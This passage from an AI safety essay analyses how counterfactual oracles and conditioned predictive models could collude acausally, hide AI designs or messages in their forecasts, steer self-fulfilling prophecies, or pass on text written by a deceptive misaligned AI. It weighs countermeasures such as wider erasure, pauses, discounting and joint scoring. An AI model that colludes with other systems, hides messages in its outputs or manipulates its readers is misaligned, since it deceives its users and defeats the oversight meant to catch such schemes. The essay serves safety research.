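The 0.1 arises because people read B's answer 999 times out of 1,000, and the AI they build then makes A's forecast exactly right. A does slightly better by being honest if B is honest, but much better by including a design if B includes one. Both oracles do best if both include designs, because the AI built by each oracle's readers rewards the other oracle. This does not require any other future AI.

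Causal oracles, which reason only about what their own answers cause, have no obvious way to move from honest answers to this arrangement. But an oracle that treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar oracle will choose can do so without communicating. Armstrong also showed that one such oracle could lead a causal oracle to join. If oracle B will include a design and oracle A can predict this, A's best answer also includes one. A developer who builds a purely causal oracle therefore isn't safe if other developers are less careful.

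Building only one oracle is also not enough, unless the oracle is sure it is the only one. Its answer could include a design for an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that did the same. For the first oracle to be rewarded, another oracle would have to exist, that oracle's readers would have to build an AI in time, and the AI would have to find and reward the first oracle's stored answer. This may be unlikely while oracles are rare.

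Hudson and Treutlein reach the related conclusion that an oracle that considers each prediction in isolation could still give a less accurate answer if it took that answer as a sign that past and future versions of itself were helping one another. They think this is especially likely when the oracle expects more questions before its current one settles, as happens when horizons overlap. They hope that training will produce causal reasoning by default, though accuracy on historical data would not show whether it had.

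Direct tests might help, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting a model in a prisoner's dilemma with itself, or in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who hunts one alone catches nothing and would do better hunting a rabbit. The choice between the two share forecasts has the same form, and the design corresponds to the stag.

Low-bandwidth oracles can cooperate more easily. People read their answers in the same world in which the oracles are rewarded, so no one has to arrange a reward in another world. In an example from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developers consider any message of up to 5 bits harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. If neither oracle can be rewarded until both have answered, each may supply half of a dangerous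 message. The paper advises checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before running the second oracle. Even a single low-bandwidth oracle could help a future AI. In cousin_it's example, an oracle recommends a course of action shortly before a misaligned AI arises. If one option would stop the AI, the oracle earns more by recommending another that lets the AI win and give the oracle the maximum reward.

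Armstrong proposed a way for an oracle to refuse all such deals. The oracle first assumes that it will give some harmless default answer and that anyone predicting it expects this. It works out what the other oracles would do in response, then chooses its own best answer while treating theirs as fixed. If oracle B expects the default from A, B gains nothing by including a design. A then gains nothing by including one either, and both answer honestly. But if someone built B to include a design whatever A does, A's best answer would again contain one, unless A recognized the trick and ignored it. Armstrong also warned that an AI reasoning this way would tend to design successors that don't, so developers would have to ensure the method survived training.

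### Ways to break the chain

Armstrong thought several precautions could reduce the risk of a bucket chain but found no clean solution. One is to widen the erasure, so that when the random draw hides the day-8 answer, it also hides every other answer any oracle publishes before the day-10 price settles. Nobody then reads the day-9 message, so nobody builds the AI that would have rewarded the day-8 oracle. For a similar reason, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* warns against asking another oracle an erased question.

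For this to work, the oracles must share one random draw. With separate draws of 1 in 1,000, the day-8 and day-9 answers would both go unread about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. Someone also has to identify every oracle whose answers appear within the horizon, including rival companies' oracles and secret ones. A single unidentified oracle could lead its readers to build an AI that rewards all the others.

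cousin_it found a simpler rule that cuts the same link. Whenever erasure hides the answer of an oracle with an N-day horizon, everyone stops using oracles for N days. In the example, an erasure on day 8 means that nobody consults an oracle on day 9 or before the price settles on day 10. There is then no day-9 message to read and no AI to pay for the day-8 answer. The rule breaks the relay between people too, since users who are writing a message in the erasure world cannot copy anything from a later one. The pause happens only in the erasure world, but that is the world the oracle predicts, so it also protects the people who read the answer.

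Because erasure is rare, cousin_it thought that a form of insurance could compensate the oracles' customers for the pause. The lost time rises quickly with the horizon and the number of oracles. With one daily question, users would lose about 0.2% of their time if the horizon were two days and about 27% if it were one year. If 1,000 companies asked daily questions with one-year horizons and all had to stop after any erasure, they would be idle more than 99% of the time. The companies could make erasure rarer, but the oracles would learn more slowly. The rule also works only if the oracle expects people to follow it.

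Neither the wider erasure nor the pause protects the day-9 oracle in the example, because the AI arises on day 10 without needing any oracle's help, and day 10 is within that oracle's horizon. The AI can still influence the day-9 oracle, but the chain no longer carries that influence back to day 1.

Shorter horizons make even that step harder. If an oracle predicts only a few minutes ahead, a new AI would have to take over and reward it within those minutes. For this reason, Armstrong thought that such oracles could safely give longer answers. cousin_it considered combining short horizons with a ban on using any oracle within the prediction range of another, which would rule out overlap. He saw that this would require worldwide coordination and would protect only past predictions, because the safety of an answer given today depends on whether people still obey the ban during the period it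 covers. They will be tempted to break it to get longer forecasts. Hudson and Treutlein note that short time steps also limit what an oracle can predict, although users might link several steps together to see further. Doing so could recreate the chain of predictions that cousin_it warned about. Short horizons also help little if a powerful misaligned AI already exists in secret, because it would not need time to arise.

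Everyone could instead agree that no prediction will extend across a certain date. If that date were the end of day 5, a question asked on day 4 would have to be settled by then, and the chain from day 10 could not reach any oracle before the date. Armstrong observed that one such date is enough to protect all the oracles before it, provided no misaligned AI arises by itself before then. Until the date passes, however, users cannot ask about anything beyond it. If forecasts usually look a year ahead, they get steadily shorter during the year before the date. A single developer could reconnect the chain by letting a prediction cross the date.

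Armstrong also considered guarding the oracle with a system that shuts it down, without reward, if an AI takeover seems imminent. The AI would have to defeat this system before it could reward the oracle. He suggested adding a steep discount on later points. The oracle predicts a quantity for each day of the coming year and earns points as it goes, but a shutdown at any time cancels all its points. Suppose an honest oracle earns one point a day on average, a perfect one earns two, and the weight of a point falls by 5% a day. An honest year is then worth about 20 points, and an AI that takes over on day 100 and makes every later prediction perfect adds only about 0.12 points.

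Armstrong argued that even a small risk of shutdown would outweigh such a reward. With these numbers, an added risk of about 0.6% would be enough. But the risk only counts against the deal if the deal causes it. An AI that attempts a takeover in the erasure world does so whatever the oracle answered, because nobody there has read the answer. If the guards would respond in the same way to every takeover, an honest oracle faces the same risk of losing its points, so the threat gives it no reason to refuse the deal. The discount still makes the reward small, but the oracle would lose even less by hiding a message in the last digits of a forecast. Discounting also weakens training on distant predictions, since a point on the last day of the year would carry less than a hundred-millionth of the weight of a point on the first.

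Developers could also try to change the future AI. An AI that considers only what its actions will cause has no motive to reward an oracle for a past answer. If every misaligned AI reasoned this way, none would reward the oracles. But this requires control over how such systems reason, when their makers have already failed to control their goals, and a single exception could start a chain. Armstrong thought the best solution was to prevent misaligned AI altogether, if people can manage it. Even then, oracles that cooperate with one another could bring about such an AI themselves.

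## How asking for an unlikely result makes an AI author more likely

The condition given to a predictive model can be evidence that a misaligned AI already exists, because something in the predicted world must have produced the observation. If people would rarely have produced it, the model gives more weight to other possible producers, which may include a capable misaligned AI. The erasure that selects a counterfactual oracle's world may be as rare as 1 in 1,000, but it provides no such evidence because a random device triggers it equally often whether or not a misaligned AI exists.

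### What evidence of ability leaves open

Adam Jermyn works through an early version of the problem in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). He imagines a language model that predicts text extremely well under any condition its user supplies. The prompt introduces Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, who answers questions in an interview and does well on test problems. Alice could be the helpful and very able researcher she claims to be, a misaligned AI that plays along until it can take over, or an overconfident person who happened to do well on the test.

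To make the overconfident person less likely, Jermyn adds proofs of 132 theorems to the prompt and attributes them to Alice. But the user can only copy out proofs that people have already found, so this cannot make Alice much more capable than the best humans. In the next version, Jermyn writes that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. An overconfident person would almost never do this, but a misaligned AI might. Jermyn notes that an AI that had taken over the world could also have manipulated the checkers. The user can guard against this by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them, though a correct proof shows only that its author is capable.

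Jermyn also proposed conditioning on a world that restricts machine learning and studies alignment for 2,000 years. A commenter objected that the most likely explanation for such observations might be that a deceptive AI took over a few years ago and is staging events so that someone will predict them and copy its output. Another participant asked why that would be more likely than people happening to do something strange.

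Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives a reason to expect the more ordinary history. A predictive model ranks the ways of meeting a condition by how likely they are, regardless of how well they serve some goal. If a user asks for a world with a lot of paperclips, the model predicts someone buying them from a shop, not a machine that converts everything into paperclips. This protects the user only while an ordinary route is the most likely one. Jose asked whether unlikely conditions might be met by other means, and warned that each added condition can take the predicted world further from what the model would normally predict.

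### From a chess game to a research paper

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the shift from human to AI authors with chess. Suppose a user conditions on an exceptionally strong game. In 1990, the most likely explanation would have been two exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.

Suppose, for illustration, that machines play 1% of recorded games in both 1990 and 2022, and that people reach the required standard in one game out of 100,000. If the machines of 1990 reach it in one game out of 10 million, a game of that standard has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a machine's. If the machines of 2022 reach it in every second game, the chance is 99.8%. The chance rises because machines have become much better at producing the kind of game the user asked for, even though their share of all games is the same. In practice, their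 share of what people publish also grows, which makes an AI author more likely even for ordinary text.

A chess player can safely study a machine's game, but text from a possibly misaligned AI is dangerous when readers will act on it. If a user conditions the model on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing a year from now, the model may predict that a deceptive AI most likely wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that this may sound far-fetched, but reply that people solving the problem within a year is also very improbable, so the prediction depends on which explanation is less unlikely.

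### The calculation

Let C be the observation the user supplies. Let M be the hypothesis that the predicted world contains a misaligned AI able and willing to produce C. Bayes' rule gives the probability of M once the model takes C as given:

P(M | C) = P(C | M) × P(M) / [P(C | M) × P(M) + P(C | not M) × (1 − P(M))]

Suppose the model starts with P(M) = 0.001 and the AI would almost certainly produce C, so P(C | M) is close to 1. P(M | C) then depends on how often C would occur without such an AI. Out of a million possible worlds, 1,000 would contain the AI.

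| P(C \| not M) | Worlds with the AI that show C | Worlds without it that show C | P(M \| C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |

Making the condition less likely removes worlds without the AI but keeps the 1,000 that contain it, so those 1,000 eventually make up most of the worlds left. If the AI controls the text in all 1,000, a model that samples its output from its predictions would write the AI's text in about 9% of runs for the second row and 91% for the last.

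*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen, 2022) states the same result as odds. If a condition has probability x without the AI, conditioning on it multiplies the odds on M by 1/x. The factors for independent conditions multiply, so several mild requests can have the same effect as one extreme request. Three conditions that each have a 1 in 10 chance raise the odds a thousandfold, from 1 to 999 to about even.

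Feeding the model's output back in as a new condition also makes an AI author more likely. A user might ask for a year of research, then condition on that research existing today and ask for another year. A year of research appearing overnight is less likely than the same research appearing over a year, so the second request is stronger evidence of an AI author than the first.

### The limit set by the baseline probability

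In this example, 0.001 is the baseline probability the model assigns to a powerful misaligned AI already existing and being able to fake the observations. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the AI can fake anything the user might condition on, no condition about the future can lower the probability of an AI author below this baseline. Once a condition is less likely than the baseline, the output is more likely to come from the AI than from people.

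A cautious user has to stop well before that point. Let t be the highest acceptable probability of M. With P(C | M) equal to 1, rearranging Bayes' rule gives

P(C | not M) ≥ [P(M) / (1 − P(M))] × [(1 − t) / t]

With a baseline of 0.001, a user who accepts a 50% risk can ask for something with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without the AI. A user who accepts only a 1% risk must ask for something with about a 10% chance, and one who accepts no more than 0.1% can ask only for something that was certain to happen anyway. With a baseline of one in a million, a user who accepts a 1% risk could ask for something with about a 1 in 10,000 chance. For results that no human society could conceivably produce, P(C | not M) is practically zero, so a capable AI is the most likely source even if the baseline is tiny.

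The baseline probability of an AI author may already be high by the time anyone can build such a powerful predictor. Hubinger and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what other AI developers are doing could be enough to make it high. The effect also depends on the model's own probabilities, which users may misjudge. In one of their examples, a model infers from its data on international politics that a major nuclear war is extremely unlikely. Users who consider war a realistic possibility might think they are conditioning on something only moderately unlikely, while the model assigns a higher probability to a hidden AI than to the war. Users can first ask the model how probable a future event is, but this would be much harder to do for an alternative version of the present.

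An AI might also come into existence during the predicted period, so P(M) generally rises the further ahead the user looks. A shorter period reduces this risk but makes P(C | not M) smaller, because people have less time to achieve the result. A full alignment solution is even less likely if the model imagines a different present instead of predicting the future. Hubinger and colleagues note that this effect might weaken if the model infers that alignment research as a whole is further along in the world the user describes. The request would then be no more improbable than the field being that advanced.

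### Ruling out mistakes and jokes

In many of the worlds without a misaligned AI, the supposed alignment solution is an April Fools' joke or the work of someone like Jermyn's overconfident Alice. Hubinger and colleagues think that distinguishing real research from fiction is a minor problem that further observations, such as signed endorsements, should solve.

But if a misaligned AI can fake the extra observations, asking for them also makes it more likely that the AI wrote the solution. Suppose that, out of a million worlds, 5,000 contain a mistaken or joking solution, 100 contain a real one, and 1,000 contain an AI's fake. At first, the chance of a real solution is 1.6% and the chance of a fake is 16%. The user then adds endorsements that eliminate 99% of the mistakes and jokes but none of the real solutions or fakes. The chance of a real solution rises to 9% and the chance of a fake to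 87%. The user is much less likely to get a mistake or a joke, but a fake is still ten times as likely as a real solution.

### Whether the AI would fake the observation

The calculation assumes that the AI has a reason to produce C. In a world where people are waiting for an alignment solution, a misaligned AI might publish a false one because the people around it could then build what it describes. An AI that has secretly taken over has less to gain in its own world from faking a more elaborate condition, such as a thousand years of careful research, and would do so mainly for readers elsewhere.

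Lucassen lists several motives for doing so. The AI might suspect that it is in a simulation, cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of a large universe, or reason like a player who pays in counterfactual mugging. In his illustration, an AI that controls whole galaxies needs only a small part of its resources to produce a thousand years of fake research. An unlikely condition can also strengthen the first motive because, as Jose notes, an agent in a very improbable world may have more reason to think it is in a simulation.

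Hubinger and colleagues accept that not every misaligned AI would care about deceiving the people who query a model, but they argue that the danger remains as long as some would and the model takes this into account. The share that would do so greatly affects the result. Suppose M now includes every misaligned AI with the necessary power, and only one in ten of them would fake the observation. P(C | M) is then about 0.1. For a condition with a 1 in 1,000 chance without such an AI, P(M | C) falls from 50% to 9%.

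The AI must also know which condition to fake. Hubinger and colleagues set P(C | M) near 1 because they assume that a superintelligence could anticipate the condition and arrange the world to match. They note that the floor drops if that probability is lower. In a comment on Lucassen's post, Jermyn pointed out that the result depends heavily on this assumption. If the AI guesses the condition correctly with probability p, the odds on M change by a factor of p/x instead of 1/x. If p is less than x, the factor is below 1 and an AI becomes less likely than before.

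Jermyn suggested using this by preparing, say, ten equally useful conditions and choosing one at random. An AI that could see the whole list would still have to guess which one the user chose. Lucassen replied with an example of four conditions that cannot occur together, each with a 1 in 8 chance of occurring naturally. An AI that prepares one of the four matches the user's choice a quarter of the time, so the odds on M double. But the user could get the same benefit by asking for any one of the four to happen. This has a natural chance of one half, and an AI could make sure of it, so the odds also double. In general, choosing at random among k such conditions, each with natural chance x, multiplies the odds by 1/(kx), exactly as the broader condition would.

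Jermyn concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that serves their purpose. Lucassen agreed but wanted a rigorous proof before abandoning randomization, which might still help in more complicated cases. Randomization could also do worse than the broader condition if the conditions can occur together, because a sufficiently powerful AI might bring about all of them and match whichever one the user picks.

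### Conditions that make an AI less likely

By Bayes' rule, conditioning on an observation raises the probability of malign superintelligence only if the observation is more likely with such a superintelligence than without it. Tomorrow's weather report, for example, is about equally likely either way, so conditioning on it changes the probability very little. Hubinger and colleagues' claim that the probability should always be higher after conditioning is therefore too strong as a general statement.

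Some observations lower the probability. Suppose a quiet year in AI development has a 90% chance if there is no misaligned AI and a 50% chance if there is one, because such an AI would often leave traces. Conditioning on a quiet year then reduces P(M) from 0.1% to about 0.06%. The probability of M before an observation equals the average of its probabilities after each observation the camera might record, weighted by how likely the model thinks each observation is. Users see the probability rise because they tend to ask for results that people rarely achieve.

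However, an AI that expected users to condition on a quiet year, and could hide its traces, would make sure the year looked quiet. P(C | M) would then be 1, so the condition could not lower the probability. The baseline is therefore the minimum probability for the strongest AI that Hubinger and colleagues consider, but the probability could fall below it for a weaker or less attentive AI.

### An AI that appears nowhere in the training data

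The calculation applies even if the training data contains no text by a superintelligent AI. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the model only has to represent the possibility that such an AI exists and might try to do something dangerous, as people already can. A good predictor will give some probability to a superintelligent AI having influenced its data unnoticed and, if it is predicting the future, to one existing by then. A prior of only one in a million becomes an even chance if the user asks for something that people would produce in only one in a million worlds. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict superintelligent misaligned AIs before any such AI exists.

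This expectation holds only to the extent that models treat prompts as evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Critics doubt that they do. A commenter on Jermyn's post asked why a model would simulate worlds at all, given that AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. The comparison concerns how detailed the model's picture of the world must be, and a model could still weigh possible authors without simulating their whole history.

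*The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024) defends further work on the approach, but reports that the 2023 paper prompted little discussion and that even its authors had mostly moved on to other subjects. One commenter there argued that the 2023 paper's safety strategy works only if models generalize almost exactly as the paper supposes, and that it is hard to tell what condition a given prompt represents. If that is right, users cannot rely on the figures in the table. A model might continue an improbable prompt in the style of ordinary human writing, without taking into account how the prompt came about. An improbable prompt would then no longer make an AI author more likely, but the user would also lose control over which world the model predicts. Another commenter expected future systems that resemble present ones to have this problem, but still considered a predictor that predicts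 a deceptive AI "a huge and important problem".

### A weak model's imitation

A model can conclude that a superintelligent AI wrote a text even if the model can't write like one. Similarly, a weak chess player may be certain that a machine played a brilliant game but be unable to predict its moves.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a poor imitation of a superintelligent misaligned AI could be dangerous. They ask the reader to imagine a human alignment researcher who is trying as hard as possible to do what such an AI would do. Trusting this researcher's advice would be very unwise, even though the researcher has only human intelligence. They suggest that hundreds of such people could pose an existential risk. A model with human-level ability that imitates a misaligned AI would be dangerous for the same reason, and users could run many copies of it.

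However, a weak model cannot reproduce a plan that it could not devise. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* makes the related point that a very capable language model might learn to write an encyclopedia entry or a scientific paper in one pass, which no human can do, and still be far from simulating an agent with an IQ of 1,000. Its training data includes what capable people write, but no comparable record of what a vastly more intelligent agent would write.

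The objection shows that a weak model is unlikely to give its readers a superintelligent AI's actual plan, but the model may still use whatever ability it has to mislead them. A deliberate flaw in a long program can be easier to plant than to find. The harm from the imitation therefore depends less on how intelligent the imagined AI is than on how well readers can check the model's work. Readers who are better at the task than the model may catch most of its attempts, but people will most want a model's research when they could not have done the work themselves.

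Users also have little reason to ask a weak model for superhuman work. Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for abilities the model does not have, because this makes an AI author more likely without making the answer better. They suggest trying a series of steadily less likely conditions, measuring the quality of the answers, and stopping when it no longer improves.

### Whether prediction helps only when it isn't needed

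Suppose a user asks for the alignment research of the next ten years and adds no other condition. If misaligned AI is unlikely to arise in that time, the answer is probably safe, but the future was probably going to be safe anyway. If misaligned AI is likely to arise, such an AI may well have written the answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that, unless users can get around this problem, predicting such futures does nothing to reduce the overall risk.

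The argument leaves out the value of getting research early. A prediction of research five years from now requires only that no misaligned AI gets control of the text within those five years, while the real future has to stay safe for much longer. In a toy example from Lucassen, solving alignment takes 35 years on average and human-level AI arrives after 25 on average, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, the chance of solving alignment first is about 8%. Predictions that saved ten years of work would raise this to 50% if none of the text came from a misaligned AI. Even if half the attempts ended in disaster because of such text, the chance of success would be 25%.

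Hubinger and colleagues reply that users can ask for a future safer than the one they expect. The condition might describe developers who coordinate more closely or test their systems more thoroughly than real developers do. Each improvement makes the condition less likely, and so raises the probability that a hidden AI is faking it. But Hubinger and colleagues think users may be able to ask for much more safety before they reach the baseline.

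How much a condition helps depends on how much it reduces the risk of a new AI and how unlikely the condition is. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a misaligned AI already exists and a 20% chance that a new one will arise during the next ten years. A condition with a 5% chance of coming about naturally might describe a decade in which people are careful enough to reduce the risk of a new AI to 2%. The condition also raises the chance that one already exists to about 2%, so the total risk falls from about 20% to 4%. A stricter condition might remove the risk of a new AI completely but have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming about naturally. That would raise the chance that a misaligned AI already exists to 50%, making the prediction far more dangerous than it would be with no condition.

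Users might ask why they should predict a better world instead of trying to bring it about. Lucassen compares the two options directly. Let n be the probability the model gives to a world without a manipulative AI before any conditions, and let c be the chance that a plan succeeds in such a world. Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c. If the user conditions on its success and reads the result, the chance that the result is genuine is

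nc / (nc + 1 − n)

With n at 0.999 and c at 0.01, as in the second row of the table, the prediction is genuine 91% of the time, but carrying out the plan succeeds only 1% of the time. Conditioning on success excludes the 99% of ordinary worlds in which the plan fails, but people who carry out the plan may be in one of those worlds.

Prediction has the better chance whenever n is greater than 1/(2 − c). This threshold is about 50% for a plan that is almost sure to fail and about 91% for a plan with a 90% chance of success. Prediction therefore has the greatest advantage when the plan is poor, as long as the model does not already assign a high probability to a hidden AI.

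The comparison favors prediction in several ways. Lucassen assumes that the users' own world contains no manipulative AI, since he considers them doomed already if it does. He also assumes that a genuine written solution is enough to succeed. Some plans produce results that can be written down. A plan that solves alignment in theory but leaves no chance to apply the solution would be terrible to carry out, yet good to predict, because the users could still apply the solution in their own world. But a prediction cannot give them a treaty that other governments have signed, or a community of trained researchers. They would still have to do most of that work themselves.

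Failure may also be worse in a prediction. A plan that fails in reality might leave time to try another, whereas Lucassen assumes that reading a manipulative AI's text is always fatal. He therefore compares the risk with the user's best alternative and proposes never using a condition whose natural probability is below

(odds of a manipulative AI) × (odds that the alternative succeeds)

Below this limit, the prediction is more likely to fail than the alternative. If the odds of a manipulative AI are about 1 in 1,000 and the alternative has an even chance of success, a user should not ask for a result with a probability below about 0.001. If the alternative has a 90% chance of success, the limit is about 0.009. Lucassen advises staying well above the limit, because going close to it would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. Users would also need to estimate the probability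 that the model itself assigns to a manipulative AI. Lucassen leaves open whether they can test for that safely.

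## Other predictors and simulations inside the predicted world

Erasure hides an oracle's answer, but another AI system can work out what the answer would have been and act on that. The answer then affects the world where it was erased, even though nobody there has read it. This can happen even if no AI rewards the oracle and both systems are honest.

### Two oracles that predict each other

Hudson and Treutlein imagine the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle (A and B) about semiconductor prices.

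1. A predicts the price in a world where nobody reads A's answer. People there still read B's answer, so A has to work out what B will say.
2. B has no information about whether erasure will hide A's answer. Erasure is rare, so B expects people to read A's answer and has to work out what A will say.
3. A's answer therefore depends on B's, which depends on A's.

Suppose a chip will cost 100 dollars next month if buyers see no forecast. If they read a forecast of 100 or more, they stock up and the price rises to 120. If they read a lower forecast, they hold off and the price falls to 80. A lone counterfactual oracle would answer 100, which is correct for its erasure world. With two oracles, 100 is wrong for both, because buyers in each oracle's erasure world still read the other's forecast and move the price to 120 or 80.

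| B's answer | Price in A's erasure world | A's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 120 | 120 | 120 |

The same table applies with A and B exchanged, so the answers are consistent only if both oracles predict 80 or both predict 120. Erasure usually doesn't occur, so people read the two matching forecasts and make them come true. Together the oracles produce a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though each left out the effect of its own answer.

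If each answer had a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of being erased, both would occasionally be hidden, and the price would then stay at 100. Under the quadratic rule, this only moves the two consistent forecasts to 80.02 and 119.98. If a single shared draw determined whether both answers were hidden, the forecast would return to 100.

The scoring rule gives neither oracle a reason to start from one outcome rather than the other. If A starts by guessing that B will say 99, it arrives at 80, and if it starts by guessing 101, it arrives at 120. Hudson and Treutlein describe such oracles as searching through possible predictions until they reach a fixed point or run out of computing power. Adding more oracles makes erasure matter even less, because hiding one answer among many hardly changes what people read.

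An oracle can steer the price if it treats its own answer as evidence of what a similar oracle will say, but not if it takes B's answer as given. Suppose prices vary by about 10 dollars around 120 but only 1 dollar around 80, where there is little trade. The expected squared error is then 100 at the higher price and 1 at the lower one, so an oracle that can steer the price does better by causing the slump.

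### Removing every oracle from the predicted world

If an oracle instead predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, it may predict that people build a replacement, because the question is evidence that they want a forecast. If the replacement has the same design, it will predict another replacement, and so on. A commenter on Hudson and Treutlein's post proposed a world in which nobody can ever read any oracle's prediction, which would make a replacement useless. Another commenter replied that people who got no answer from one oracle would build another that worked, and that it is much stranger to suppose that all possible oracles are silenced than that one is.

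Developers also can't train an oracle on a world in which oracles are impossible, because they can't observe one, even though they can hide a real answer for a week. It is also unclear what should count as an oracle, since trading software and human forecasters can produce self-fulfilling prophecies too. Some questions would no longer be useful to ask. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that a world without AI might still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

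They also consider replacing the oracle in the predicted world with a simple forecaster that gives fixed probabilities. The real oracle would then predict how people respond to that forecaster, which ends the loop after one step. In the chip example, a replacement that always announces 105 leads to a prediction of 120, and one that always announces 95 leads to 80. Each replacement gives a single correct answer, but that answer depends on which replacement is chosen.

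### Conditioning on people ignoring the output

A predictive model can enter the same loop, because its training data includes earlier forecasts and people's reasoning about how others will respond to them. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model might follow the loop only to a certain depth, or fill in the missing forecasts from some prior. They don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but nobody knows which prior the model would use.

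A user might try to avoid the loop by conditioning on everybody ignoring the model's output, but people rarely ignore a powerful predictor they have built. Suppose they ignore it in 1 world out of 10,000. Suppose a misaligned AI has secretly taken over in 1 world out of 1,000, and nobody uses the predictor in half of those takeover worlds. Out of 10 million worlds, nobody uses the predictor in about 5,000 because of a takeover and in about 1,000 for other reasons. Conditioning on an ignored output therefore raises the chance of a takeover from 0.1% to about 83%.

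Hubinger and colleagues instead propose the random draw that imitates erasure, in which the user conditions on the number that means nobody looks. The developers' commitment to the draw isn't suspicious if they have made it or would be willing to. A fair draw, like erasure, is no evidence of a takeover, so the chance of a takeover stays at 0.1% even if that number comes up only once in 1,000 draws.

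But an AI could have hacked the generator or tricked the developers into using one that wasn't random. If one in ten AIs that had taken over would rig the draw to hide the output, observing the 1 in 1,000 result would raise the chance of a takeover to about 9%. If the developers used a coin flip instead, the chance would rise only to 0.11%, because the result would be likely even without a takeover. But to keep their commitment, they would have to give up half of their real answers.

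People in the predicted world may notice the unlikely draw too. If they first thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that they exist only inside a prediction in which the draw always comes out this way, seeing it should raise their estimate to about 1 in 2. They might then stop behaving normally and write for whoever is reading the prediction. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example in which people run a company by asking a model to predict interviews with Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might work out from the questions what his answers are for.

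Even a perfectly fair draw leaves other predictors in the world. They may forecast this model's output because they expect people to read it, and people may act on their forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues therefore conclude that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI systems at all. When the concern is a manipulative author, they would accept well-behaved AI systems, but here even an honest predictor can restart the loop. A world that meets this stricter requirement is less probable than one with no misaligned AI, so its probability is closer to the baseline probability of a hidden one.

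### Predictors blind to their own consequences

Another approach changes the predictor instead of the world it predicts. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world when choosing that answer. It treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has no incentive to choose an answer for its effects.

A counterfactual oracle is not necessarily consequence-blind. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight may pick the answer that will impress their friends, even though the question is about a fictional world. Similarly, an oracle could describe the erasure world but choose its words to influence the real one. Hudson and Treutlein argue that predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

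A fully consequence-blind oracle would have to ignore many kinds of influence. An answer can affect its own accuracy through the people who read it, through other AI systems that predict it, and through what it indicates about the answers of similar oracles. It can also change which questions people ask next. An oracle that reasons causally ignores only what its answer indicates about similar oracles. To be consequence-blind, it must also ignore how other agents will react to its answer.

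Nobody has a reliable way to train an oracle to be unaware of itself. Developers could try to withhold all information about its existence, but it might infer that it exists from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. Even if it doesn't, the self-referential loop may remain. An oracle with an accurate picture of the world may model the computer it runs on without recognizing that computer as itself. It would then predict a copy that predicts another copy, and might still settle on a fixed point, though it would not have selected that point for a purpose.

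*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) leaves predictors aware of their influence but removes the reward for using it. Suppose a user asks a predictor how likely each of two actions is to succeed and will choose the more likely one. The true chances are 50% and 25%. Under a logarithmic score, an honest predictor expects about −0.69, because the user picks the first action and its outcome is hard to predict. If the predictor falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the user picks the second and the predictor expects a higher score, about −0.56. Hudson proposes asking two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the user toward a more predictable action then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains.

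Hudson tested this in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Predictors trained in competition became more accurate about all the actions. Predictors trained without competition learned to steer which action was chosen, and their average accuracy across the actions rose early in training, then fell sharply. The proofs assume that the competing predictors have the same information, and Hudson has not yet tested the method on real-world data.

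Neither competition nor consequence-blindness removes another AI's text from a prediction, because repeating that text is still the most accurate answer.

### Influence from a believed simulation

An AI can also influence a prediction without existing in the world the user asks about. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a predictor that receives data from a sensor and must predict what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room with no AI in it. But the predictor's data might come from a simulation of the room, and whoever ran it could replace the person's text at the end.

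If the model gives enough weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation, it will predict whatever it expects the simulation's operators to show it. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. They worry that a future misaligned AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence its output.

The worry goes back to an argument that Paul Christiano made in 2016, according to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. It concerns an idealized predictor that uses the universal prior, a rule introduced by Ray Solomonoff. The rule treats every computer program as a possible source of the data and gives shorter programs more weight:

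weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. To predict, the rule discards every program that doesn't fit the data so far and takes a weighted vote among the rest. No computer could carry this out in full, but the rule would be extremely accurate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that, for any binary sequence that a program can generate, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest such program. This limits the number of errors but not the harm they do, so the predictor could still be wrong about the decision that matters most.

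Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how this could happen. Suppose the predictor has to guess what a person will type next. One program that fits the data might simulate the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the universe from its beginning. A fourth might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy out what the person types. This last program could be the shortest, and the rule considers only a program's length, not how long it takes to run.

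The inhabitants of that universe might then take control of the prediction as follows.

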